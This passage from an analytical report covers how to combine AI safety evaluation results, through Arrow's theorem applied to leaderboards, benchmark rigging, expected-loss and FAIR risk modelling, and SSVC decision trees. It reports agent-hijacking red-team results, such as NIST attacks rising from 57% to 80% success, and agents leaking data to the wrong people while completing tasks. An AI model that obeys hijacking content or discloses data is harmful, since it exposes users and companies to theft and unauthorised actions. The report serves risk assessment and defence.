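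The rule could instead declare a tie whenever the tests split two to one, which works for these three models but fails for other rankings. Suppose two tests rank three models X, Y, Z from best to worst, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. X then ties with Z, and Z ties with Y, so a consistent ranking must also tie X with Y. But all three tests put X above Y, so the Pareto condition requires X to rank above Y.

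This argument covers only rules that treat all tests alike and all models alike. Arrow's proof shows that unequal treatment doesn't help either, unless one test becomes a dictator.

### How a third model changes the winner

The mean win rate always produces a ranking, but it breaks independence. Suppose three of five tests rank the models X, Y, Z, and the other two rank them Y, Z, X.

| Model | Win rate on the first three tests | Win rate on the other two | Mean win rate | Mean win rate without Z |
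|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Z | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | – |

Removing Z from the leaderboard moves X ahead of Y, although no result for X or Y has changed. A buyer choosing only between X and Y therefore gets opposite advice depending on whether Z is listed. Z should not affect that choice, since Y beats it on every test and nobody would have a reason to buy it. The buyer would do better to ignore the mean win rate and compare X and Y directly on the tests that matter for the job.

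The reversal also lets the maker of Y cheat. It can push Y past X by entering Z, a weaker version of Y with the same strengths and weaknesses.

The same thing can happen to models A and B. Suppose the evaluator adds three models, each rated 4 for hijacking and 3 for everything else, which makes them worse than B on every failure type. A's mean win rate stays at 0.75, but B's rises from 0.25 to 0.81, so B now ranks first. Adding these models is no reason to prefer B, though B may well be the better choice for an email assistant.

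Defenders of the mean win rate can reply that Z is not irrelevant. On two tests Y is far enough ahead of X for another model to fit between them, whereas on the other three X and Y are next to each other. This may mean that Y's wins are larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes a similar objection from Gerry Mackie, who argued that voters' opinions of Ralph Nader were relevant to comparing George W. Bush with Al Gore in 2000, because Nader was on the ballot.

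The reply is somewhat persuasive when only ranks are available. But a leaderboard usually has the raw results, which show how large each gap is. The number of models ranked between two others is a poor substitute, because a huge gap can have no models in it and a tiny one can have ten.

Such reversals also occur in real data. On world history questions, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models by their average rank for accuracy, time and answer length, a method that gives the same order as the mean win rate. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but fairly quick, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

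### If results on different tests are comparable

Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's "psychic magnitude" to another's, so his framework uses only the order in which each person ranks the candidates and ignores how strongly they prefer one to another. The economist Amartya Sen later worked out what happens when a rule can use more information.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that Arrow's theorem holds even when each voter's preferences have a numerical strength, if every voter has a separate scale with its own unit and zero. A company testing AI models would be in this position if its bias team and security team each designed a sensible scale without comparing the two.

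The theorem stops applying when something is comparable across the scales. Different kinds of comparability permit different rules.

| What is comparable | Rule it permits | Safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Levels: a 3 for bias is as bad as a 3 for hijacking | Compare the worst ratings | B |
| Units: one step adds the same harm on every scale | Compare sums or averages | A |
| Limits: each scale has a fixed point beyond which results are unacceptable | Count the limits each model breaks | B, if the limit is 3 |

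With the right kind of comparability, each of these rules meets Sen's versions of all five conditions, although the counting rule needs a test chosen in advance to break ties. The counting rule also needs the least information. Two teams can stretch their scales however they like, as long as neither moves the point at which a result becomes unacceptable.

Arrow's reason for rejecting comparisons is much weaker for AI failures than for people's preferences, because an evaluator who compares a leak of 200,000 CVs with a biased shortlist doesn't have to add up feelings in different minds. The comparison may be rough, but methods such as swing weighting can turn it into usable weights. The theorem doesn't rule out a weighted sum based on such judgements. Adding a third model leaves the sums for models A and B unchanged as long as nobody rescales the tests.

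### If some combinations of rankings never occur

Arrow required an answer for every combination of rankings because he wanted a rule that people could adopt before knowing anyone's preferences. He accepted that this requirement is too strong when some combinations can't arise. Gordienko and colleagues argue that it is too strong for AI leaderboards, because measures of the same models tend to be related in systematic ways. They identify three patterns, any one of which guarantees that majority comparison gives a consistent ranking and meets Arrow's remaining conditions, though the first two do so only when the number of measures is odd.

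- **Single-peakedness.** The models can be arranged along a line so that each measure has one best point and results get worse in both directions from it.
- **Group separability.** Any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each measure places one group entirely above the other. Different measures may favour different groups.
- **Near-consensus.** Any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

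Results on questions about human ageing illustrate single-peakedness. GPT-4 Turbo was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. With the models on a line and GPT-4 in the middle, accuracy peaks at one end, speed at the other, and brevity in the middle. Each measure favours a different model, but there is no cycle because GPT-4 beats each of the others on two of the three measures.

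To see how common these patterns are, the researchers paired each of 83 sets of models with each of 42 sets of measures from the HELM data, giving 3,486 combinations. In 46.5% of them, at least one pattern held in all 57 subjects. Single-peakedness held in every subject in 99% of combinations when all the measures were kinds of accuracy, but in only 33% when the measures included time or answer length.

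The 99% is less impressive than it looks because the four accuracy measures are nearly the same test. They differ only in how they treat extra text and small formatting differences. Bias, leakage, hijacking and unauthorised action are probably more like the mixture of accuracy, time and length, though the study did not test any measure of harm.

Majority comparison can also give a consistent ranking when none of the patterns holds. For individual subjects, it gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for randomly generated rankings. With one accuracy measure plus time and length, the figure was 81%. Gordienko and colleagues also report cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they searched for them deliberately, and 22 models give 1,540 possible trios in which to find one. Most of the sets in the main test had five models or fewer, and the patterns were less common in larger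 sets.

The results were worse on OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning datasets. Only 4 of 80 datasets fitted one of the patterns, although 40 gave a consistent ranking. Another 21 had no consistent ranking, but one model beat every other, which is enough for a buyer who needs only one model. For the remaining 19, the researchers looked for the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. In 18 cases this produced a shortlist, from which the buyer could choose based on what mattered most for the job.

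### Diverse tests and unstable rankings

*Beyond Arrow* is partly a reply to *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024). Zhang and Hardt measured how often and how badly leaderboards go wrong, which Arrow's theorem doesn't predict. They studied eleven leaderboards that use win rates and seven that use averages, and found that the more a leaderboard's tests disagreed, the more its ranking could change for reasons that should not matter.

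For each win-rate leaderboard, the researchers took the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of weaker models whose addition would most disturb the order of that top group. On more than half of the leaderboards, at least one top model could move by half the length of the top group or more. However, seven of the eleven leaderboards had only 26 models, so the top group was about five models and half its length was two places. Because the search looked for the worst case, the figures don't show what happens when ordinary new models are added.

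Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averages, so Zhang and Hardt used a different disturbance for the other seven leaderboards. They calculated what would happen if they replaced some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that test without changing their expected order, so they call it an irrelevant change. Disagreement correlated more strongly here with how much the ranking moved, at 0.96 on one measure of movement and 0.77 on another.

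But shrinking the differences on one test affects an average just as reducing that test's weight does, and the calculation allowed those differences to shrink to a hundredth of their original size or less. An evaluator who cut the weight on hijacking by that much would be changing the priorities behind the leaderboard, so a change in the ranking is unsurprising. Some of the correlation is also unavoidable, because if every test ranked the models identically, neither new weights nor new models could alter the order.

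The finding still matters for safety scores because evaluators deliberately choose failure types that differ. They should therefore expect a ranking based on win rates to depend on which models are compared.

### How many tests a developer must train on

Win rates depend on which models are compared, which is a reason to avoid them, but they make it harder for a developer to cheat by training a model on the test questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tests a developer would have to train a given model on to rank it first. They assumed that training on a test gives the model a perfect score on that test and doesn't change its scores on the others.

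| Rule | MMLU: 57 tests, 22 models | BIG-Bench Hard: 24 tests, 4,507 models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority comparison | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The numbers are medians across all the models. An invented example shows why averages are easier to rig than mean win rates. Suppose a leaderboard has eleven models and ten tests. The best model scores 65% on every test, and the worst scores 30%. If the worst model's developer trains it to score 100% on five tests, its average rises to 65%, tying with the best model. But its mean win rate is only 0.5, because it is first on those five tests and still last on the other five, while the best model's is 0.95. To overtake the best model on mean win rate, the developer has to train on all ten tests.

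The advantage is less clear for models near the top, whose developers have the most to gain. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tests or fewer could bring 0.98% of models to first place under the average, 0.49% under the mean win rate and 0.33% under majority comparison. Assuming perfect scores also overstates the gain from cheating, since leaked questions often help only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks. The study also leaves out the trick of entering a weak sibling model, which raises a model's win rate but not its average score.

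Gordienko and colleagues report that HELM's 2025 leaderboard of model capabilities switched from the mean win rate to the mean score, because win rates depend on which other models are present and can change a lot when scores change slightly. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the project stopped adding evaluations to its leaderboards in June 2026, so new models will no longer change its older win-rate rankings.

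### What the theorem means for safety scores

Arrow's theorem is a good argument against converting test results into ranks in the hope of not having to choose weights. The evaluator will still have to let other models affect how two models compare, let one test override all the others, or accept that some sets of results have no ranking.

Arrow's theorem doesn't prove that every composite score is arbitrary, because it doesn't apply to a weighted sum with defensible exchange rates between harms, or to a count of how many limits a model exceeds. A critic of either kind of score has to show that the exchange rates or limits are wrong, and the theorem can't help with that.

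Meeting Arrow's conditions doesn't make a ranking good, either. The theorem applies only when there are at least three models. With two, ranking them by the number of tests on which each does better meets all five conditions. Across the four failure types, this method ranks A above B by three to one, even for a company that wants an email assistant.

The theorem applies most directly when the people affected by a choice disagree. Suppose an employer is choosing between three hiring models. Job applicants rank them X, Y, Z because they care most about bias, the security team ranks them Y, Z, X, and the managers who will use the model rank them Z, X, Y. Majority voting produces a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. More accurate tests won't remove the cycle if each group already understands the results. The groups would have to agree on whose losses matter more, or give someone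 the authority to decide.

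## Expected loss, linked failures and the choice of what to fix

Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out a weighted sum if somebody can defend its exchange rates between harms. The best-developed such sum is *expected loss*. An analyst multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results in one unit, usually money. A loss of $10,000 then counts ten times as much as a loss of $1,000, so nobody has to guess how much worse a score of 5 is than a score of 3.

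### Scenarios, probabilities and losses

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, describe a risk by answering three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how much damage it would do. The analyst lists every scenario with its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The expected loss is

*p*₁ × *x*₁ + *p*₂ × *x*₂ + …

and so on down the list. If the probabilities are per year and the damage is in euros, the result is in euros per year, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains.

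Unlike the ratings for models A and B, this calculation can account for how a company will use a model. In an invented example, attackers send an email assistant 1,000 malicious emails a year. Model A obeys 8% of them and model B obeys 2%, and each successful attack costs the company 500 dollars.

| Expected yearly loss in dollars | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking, when the model reads email | 40,000 | 10,000 |
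| All other failures | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Total for an email assistant | 45,000 | 25,000 |
| Total for summarising a private archive | 5,000 | 15,000 |

B ranks first for email and A for the archive. *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical method for tracking AI risk, likewise treats risk as changing with a model's data and conditions of use. The probabilities and losses are not directly observable, so the method has to estimate them, as any company would.

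### FAIR and the loss exceedance curve

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is one of the most popular ways to estimate security losses. The Open Group, an industry consortium, publishes it as a standard. The consortium's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1* breaks risk down into how often losses happen and how large they are.

Model A's hijacking loss fits this scheme. The 1,000 malicious emails are the *threat event frequency*, and the 8% success rate is the *vulnerability*, the chance that an attack causes a loss. Multiplying them gives a *loss event frequency* of 80 a year. The *loss magnitude* is 500 dollars per event. An analyst who can't count attacks can estimate their frequency from how often attackers come into contact with the system and how likely they are to act when they do.

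Nobody knows these numbers exactly, so FAIR analysts use ranges. Suppose the company expects 300 to 3,000 malicious emails a year, a success rate of 4% to 12%, and a cost of $100 to $5,000 per success. A computer draws one value from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. The lowest possible result is $1,200 a year and the highest is $1.8 million.

The analyst can turn the simulated years into a *loss exceedance curve*, which gives the probability that a year's losses will exceed a given amount. Verisk's *Exceedance probability curve* describes how insurance analysts do this. They sort the simulated losses from largest to smallest and divide each loss's rank by the number of years. In a simulation of 10,000 years, this gives a probability of 0.01% for the largest loss and 5% for the 500th largest.

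The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1* warns analysts against false precision. But a range can be accurate and still too wide to use, as when someone building a hangar is told that a Boeing 787's wingspan is between 1 and 1,000 feet. An estimate is precise enough when a narrower range would not change the decision. By that standard, the range from 1,200 dollars to 1.8 million is too wide for most purposes, but narrow enough to reject a defence that costs 2 million a year.

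FAIR also assumes that its factors are independent, which can bias even the average. Suppose that in half of all years amateurs send 500 malicious emails and succeed with 4%, and in the other half professionals send 1,500 and succeed with 12%. The averages are still 1,000 emails and 8%, and multiplying them gives 80 successes a year. The true average is (20 + 180) / 2, or 100.

### Rare disasters and what decision theory adds

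Kaplan and Garrick call it misleading to define risk as expected loss, or probability times consequence, because this treats a rare disaster as equal to a frequent nuisance. In their view, the risk is the whole curve of probability against consequence, and since that curve is itself uncertain, a full account needs a family of curves. Two invented systems illustrate the problem with using only the average.

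| | Support chatbot | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| What may happen each year | 50% chance of losing 180,000 dollars | 1% chance of losing 9 million dollars |
| Expected loss | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Chance of losing more than 100,000 | 50% | 1% |
| Chance of losing more than 1 million | 0% | 1% |

Neither system is riskier at every level of loss, so the curves alone don't rank them. Decision theory can rank them if the owner says how bad losses of different sizes would be. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising *expected utility*, the probability-weighted average of the values they attach to the outcomes. Those values need not be proportional to the money gained or lost.

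Suppose the owner of both systems has 10 million dollars and thinks each halving of that wealth would be equally bad. The utility of wealth is then its logarithm. Keeping the payments agent for a year is as good as having, for certain,

(10 million)^0.99 × (1 million)^0.01 = 9.77 million dollars.

The owner should therefore be willing to pay up to about 228,000 dollars to remove the agent's risk. The same calculation for the chatbot gives about 90,000 dollars, barely more than its expected loss. An owner with 10 billion dollars would pay about 90,000 dollars to remove either risk.

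A company can also report a measure of its worst years. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) recommends two measures that banks use. *Value at risk* at the 95% level is the smallest amount that a company's losses will not exceed in at least 95% of years. It is 180,000 dollars for the chatbot but zero for the payments agent, because the disaster happens less often than one year in twenty. A company that reported only this figure would hide the disaster even more than if it reported the average loss. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst 5% of years, which is 180,000 dollars for the chatbot and 1.8 million for the agent.

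Kaplan and Garrick accept that a utility function can reduce the curves to one number, but warn that this loses a great deal of information. They suggest showing decision-makers the curves for two designs and asking whether the safer one is worth its extra cost. They also argue that no risk is acceptable by itself, since a sensible person takes a risk only for some benefit and only if no better option exists. So the owner of the payments agent cannot decide whether to keep it from the 228,000 dollar figure alone, and also needs to know what the agent earns and what the alternatives would cost.

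### Putting AI risks into dollars

The research organisation SaferAI has made one of the first systematic attempts to estimate AI risks in money. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, the second paper multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. It breaks an attack into steps and estimates the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one did.

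The researchers first estimated the yearly damage without AI, then the damage that AI of a given ability would add. They measured ability by the hardest task an AI system could complete on two tests of hacking skill. For one ransomware scenario, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed them and then revised them. For the other scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

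In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in 2025 raised the expected damage. Human experts and simulated experts both estimated one scenario, and the increases in damage that the human experts estimated were sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups' probabilities differed by no more than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

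Two scenarios showed expected damage falling when attackers got AI. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would get in the attackers' way, and partly to the width of their ranges. For quantities, the method calculates an average as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

An expert who thinks an attack will most likely cost $2 million, but could cost anywhere from $1 million to $21 million, implies an average cost of $5 million. If a second expert gives the same minimum and most likely cost but a maximum of $9 million, the average is $3 million. The experts agree about the typical attack, but their expected losses differ by $2 million because they assume different maximum losses, which neither has observed.

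The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet. They publish the figures so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, which is hard to do with ratings such as "high" and "moderate" or a score from 1 to 5. A company can also compare an estimate in dollars or deaths with a limit, as American aviation regulators do when they require that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Few AI companies have stated such a limit. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve safety policies, and all of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will tolerate.

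The main obstacle is a lack of data on past harm. Even insurers may have little of it, since *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that in March 2026 more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents was in "silent coverage", meaning policies that cover the risk without pricing it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) builds a pricing model for agents from records of cyberattacks, software failures and AI incidents, but treats none of these records as direct evidence of how often agents will cause claims.

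Scenarios that nobody has thought of are even harder to estimate. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a line called "other" to the list of scenarios and estimating its probability from the number of years in which nothing unforeseen has happened. If an analyst starts by treating every yearly probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, then after *n* years without such an event, the estimate for the next year is 1 / (*n* + 2). This gives about 2% after 50 years, which may be useful for an old industry. After two years with a new kind of agent, it gives 25%, mostly because of the starting assumption.

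### Attack rates are not losses

Most AI test results lack the information needed to calculate a loss. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

Yu and colleagues recommend at least weighting each rate by how often people make that kind of request. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, the results per 100,000 requests are as follows.

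| Type of request | Not refused | Share of real requests | Expected cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last two figures differ from the paper's, which are about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content. The paper's figures don't match its own inputs, and the error reverses the order of the two categories. The recommendation is sound, because similar refusal rates can go with very different amounts of exposure. But these figures only count cases, and one answer that helps somebody harm themselves may matter more than 900 explicit stories.

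The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a similar problem when it tested how easily attackers could hijack agents. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests on an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a large amount of data. Success rates differed widely between tasks. Data theft had a low success rate but was among the most damaging, while running a malicious program was both damaging and often successful. NIST recommends reporting each task's results as well as the average.

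The average success rate of attacks can mislead a developer about which failure to fix. Suppose, as an invented example, that hijackers succeed 90% of the time at sending a harmless email, which costs $10, and 10% of the time at stealing data, which costs $100,000. The average success rate is 50%, but the expected loss per attempt is $9 for the emails and $10,000 for the thefts. A defence that blocks every email and no thefts cuts the average to 5% but prevents almost no damage, while one that blocks every theft and no emails cuts it only to 45% but prevents nearly all the damage.

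The NIST evaluation also found that the success rate depends on the attacker's persistence and skill. When testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each try had independently had a 57% chance of success, 25 tries would almost always have succeeded, so some tasks must have resisted repeated attempts much better than others. In a separate test, attacks designed for the model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. An analyst who used 11% in a FAIR calculation would have understated the loss from a skilled attacker by a factor of seven.

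### Harms without a price, and losses to other people

Some harms have no agreed price. The recruitment service's bias keeps 500 applicants a year off shortlists, and no market sets the value of a fair chance at an interview. If the analyst values each lost chance at 400 dollars, the yearly loss is 200,000 dollars. That price plays the same role as a weight in a composite score, so the disagreements about incommensurable harms apply to it too. But it at least has a clear meaning, and people can argue about whether 400 dollars is too low.

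SaferAI avoided some of this difficulty by starting with cyberattacks, which cause a lot of measurable economic damage. Murray and colleagues expect their method to extend to weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but they don't claim that it works for diffuse harms such as disruption of the job market. Like those harms, bias accumulates over many small decisions. If companies price only the failures that are easy to price, bias may count as zero, as it did under CVSS.

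The choice of whose losses to count can matter even more than the price. FAIR measures risk to the "primary stakeholder", the person or organisation that bears the economic loss, usually the company doing the analysis. Consumers whose data leak are "secondary stakeholders". Harm to them affects the result only if it costs the company money, for example in fines, compensation or lost business.

This is reasonable for a company deciding how much insurance to buy, but it can badly understate the harm to others. A bias that costs rejected applicants 200,000 dollars a year might cost the company only 20,000 in fines and compensation. Disasters are understated too, because a company worth 10 million dollars cannot lose much more than that. If its agent did a billion dollars of damage, the company's calculation would omit nearly all of the loss, which would fall on other people. A regulator using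 the same scenarios should therefore expect different totals.

### Linked failures

Expected losses add up correctly even when one failure makes another more likely. Suppose a hijacking and a leak each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year, and each would cost 1 million dollars. The expected total is 200,000 dollars however closely the two are linked. But the chance of losing 2 million dollars in one year is 1% if they are independent and 10% if they always happen together. Anyone who needs to know how likely the worst case is, such as an insurer or a company with small reserves, has to know about the links.

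Failures can also be linked across companies, because many businesses build on models from the same few developers and one fault could affect them all at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports an insurance broker's view that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but cannot easily price simultaneous losses from a failure at a shared AI provider. Different models can also fail together. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes families of attacks that worked on several models, and attacks that succeeded against the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones.

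Statisticians have good tools for modelling linked failures, but *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that there is too little loss history to show how strongly extreme AI losses are linked. For now, analysts have to use figures from other events, such as cloud outages.

Within one company, links between failures affect which ones are worth fixing. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) observes that stealing data is often the purpose of a hijacking. But agents also leak data without being hijacked. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea gave agents 12 realistic tasks with no attacker present, and the agents still disclosed information to the wrong people, often while completing the task successfully.

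In the following invented example, a company has estimated its yearly losses, in thousands of dollars, and traced how much of each loss begins with a hijack.

| Failure type | Yearly loss | Begins with a hijack | Has another cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Bias | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Hijacking (direct losses) | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Unauthorised action | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 750 | 400 | 350 |

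Hijacking is the better category to fix first, although it is only the third-largest and a manager who goes by the second column will start with leakage, the largest. A fix that stops 80% of leaks saves 240. A fix that stops 80% of hijacks also prevents the leaks and unauthorised actions that would have followed, so it saves 80% of 400, or 320.

The figures in the second column are correct, but they record where the damage appeared, and a fix acts on its cause. Sorting losses by cause would put hijacking first, at 400. The company must then subtract the 250 that began with a hijack from leakage and unauthorised action, because counting it in both places would raise the total from 750 to 1,000.

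*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into a risk formula. It describes each failure as a path through a system, for example from a corrupted sensor to a bad calculation to a robot's unsafe movement. A safeguard's score is the probability of catastrophe without it divided by the probability with it. A safeguard that isn't on the path scores 1, meaning no benefit. In the paper's simulation of a warehouse robot, the safeguards together score 1.527 and the probability of catastrophe with them is 0.506, so without them it would have been about 0.77.

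The ratio is easy to interpret, but the overall score is harder. The robot's score is 2,563,283, which is not an amount of money or anything else, and Karim and colleagues say that readers should use it only for comparisons. The score is given to seven digits, which is far more precision than the inputs can support.

### Choosing several fixes at once

A company can usually afford more than one fix. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argues that ranking the fixes and working down the list until the money runs out generally fails to choose the best set. The criticism extends to systems for rating software vulnerabilities. Cox's argument concerns fixes whose benefits are uncertain and correlated, but ranking can also fail when fixes are linked in a simpler way.

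Suppose the company in the example can also buy a fix that removes 80% of the bias losses, which saves 160. All three fixes cost the same, and the company can afford two. If the leak fix and the hijacking fix miss cases independently of each other, the savings are as follows.

| Fixes | Yearly saving (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|
| Hijacking alone | 320 |
| Leakage alone | 240 |
| Bias alone | 160 |
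| Hijacking and leakage | 432 |
| Hijacking and bias | 480 |
| Leakage and bias | 400 |

The two top-ranked fixes together save 432 rather than 560, because both would have stopped many of the same leaks. Once the company has made the hijacking fix, the leak fix adds only 112, so the bias fix is the better second choice. That choice doesn't depend on the exact overlap between the fixes, because the leak fix would add only 120 even if it caught every hijack-related leak that the hijacking fix missed.

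To rank the fixes, the company only needs to price a harm precisely enough to know whether it is above or below a threshold. The bias fix should be the second purchase, ahead of the leak fix, if it saves more than 112,000 dollars a year. It would put 400 of the 500 affected applicants back on shortlists, so the company only has to decide whether unfairly missing a shortlist is worse than losing 280 dollars. If the company counts only its own bias losses of 20,000 dollars, the bias fix saves 16,000 dollars and the leak fix comes second.

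Recalculating the ranking after each purchase finds the best pair in this example, but it doesn't always work. Suppose no bias fix exists, and the company could instead require human approval for risky actions. This would prevent 80% of direct hijacking losses and 80% of unauthorised-action losses, but no leaks, saving 200. Approval and the leak fix don't overlap, so together they save 440. Pairing the hijacking fix with the leak fix saves 432, and pairing it with approval saves 392. A company that buys the hijacking fix first, because it is the best single fix, therefore can't end up with the best pair.

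Ranking fixes can lead to the wrong choice when their costs differ, even if the fixes are independent. With a budget of 100, suppose one fix costs 60 and saves 90, while two others cost 50 each and save 70 each. The first saves the most, both in total and per dollar, but buying it leaves too little for either of the others, which together would save 140.

Three hypothetical fixes of equal cost, each with a 50% chance of working, illustrate Cox's case of uncertain, correlated benefits. Two are filters that rely on the same AI detector, so they either both work or both fail, and each saves 100 if it works. The third limits what the agent can access. It works or fails independently of the filters and saves 90 if it works. Any score calculated for each fix separately ranks the filters first. Buying both filters has a higher expected saving than buying one filter and the access limit (100 against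 95), but it also has a higher chance of saving nothing (50% against 25%). A company that could not survive a complete failure should probably choose one filter and the access limit.

Picking fixes from the top of a ranked list gives the best set if the fixes cost the same, each saves the same amount whichever others are made, and the company cares only about the expected total. Correlation between failures then makes no difference to the choice. These conditions may roughly hold for a team patching unrelated flaws, but they fit poorly for a company whose leaks mostly begin with hijacks, because the savings from fixing each would overlap.

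Cox recommends choosing the whole set of fixes together, as an investor chooses a portfolio. Ten possible fixes make only 1,024 sets, which a computer can check in an instant. Estimating how the fixes interact is harder. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends doing this with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Analysts can start with expert judgement and update it as evidence arrives. For the company in the example, the most useful evidence would be a record of whether a hijack came before each leak.

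## Reporting for a decision: decision trees, thresholds and profiles

A company that can price its losses can choose fixes by how much money they save. Most evaluators can't price the failures they find, but someone still has to decide whether to buy a model, repair it or hold it back. Evaluators can make that decision easier by reporting results in a form that suits it. Each of the four uses of a combined score calls for a different form.

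| Use | What the reader has to decide | Suitable report |
|---|---|---|
| Compare models | Which one to buy | Separate results, with the weights at which the order changes |
| Choose what to fix | What to do about each failure | A recommended action for each failure |
| Decide on release | Whether any risk is too high | Each risk against its own limit |
| Inform the public | Whether to trust a product for a given job | The limits it meets or misses, with results as plain counts |

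### SSVC: an action instead of a score

SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) recommends an action for each software flaw, whereas CVSS assigns a number. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed SSVC in 2019, and *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) set out version 2 and its six design goals. The method should output decisions, and it should advise different groups differently, because a firm that writes a patch faces a different choice from a firm that installs it. Both its inputs and its outputs should be qualitative, with no unjustified switch to arithmetic in between. The reasoning behind the method should be public, and an interested non-expert should be able to follow how it reached a result.

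CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* argues against scores on the grounds that "Decisions are not numbers." A number can sometimes lead straight to a decision, as when parents take a child with a temperature of 40.5°C to hospital. But CVSS scores have a tolerance of half a point, so CERT/CC calculates that a flaw scored 8.9 is 60% "high" and 40% "critical". CERT/CC thinks numbers are more useful when good data exist and everyone agrees on how to measure, and that software flaws don't yet meet either condition.

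SSVC therefore uses decision trees. An analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action. Suppliers, users and coordinators of software fixes have separate trees. The US cybersecurity agency's version, which CISA (2022) wrote for government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, has four questions:

- **Exploitation.** Is there no sign of an attack, a publicly known method, or reliable evidence that attackers are already using the flaw?
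- **Automatable.** Could an attacker reliably automate every step up to and including the break-in?
- **Technical impact.** Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the software?
- **Mission and well-being.** How much do essential work and public welfare depend on the affected system?

The tree maps 36 combinations to four outcomes. *Track* means fixing the flaw on the ordinary update schedule. *Track\** means the same schedule, but the flaw needs closer watching, and CISA's *SSVC Calculator* recommends a second opinion. *Attend* means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than usual. *Act* means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing the flaw as soon as possible.

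| Exploitation | Automatable | Control gained | Low importance | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Partial | Track | Track | Track |
| None | No | Total | Track | Track | Track\* |
| None | Yes | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| None | Yes | Total | Track | Track | Attend |
| Known method | No | Partial | Track | Track | Track\* |
| Known method | No | Total | Track | Track\* | Attend |
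| Known method | Yes | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| Known method | Yes | Total | Track | Track\* | Attend |
| Active | No | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| Active | No | Total | Track | Attend | Act |
| Active | Yes | Partial | Attend | Attend | Act |
| Active | Yes | Total | Attend | Act | Act |

Suppose attackers are already using a flaw that gives them total control, but can't automate the attack. The right action is Track on an unimportant system, Attend on one of medium importance and Act on an essential one. The CVSS base score would be the same for all three systems.

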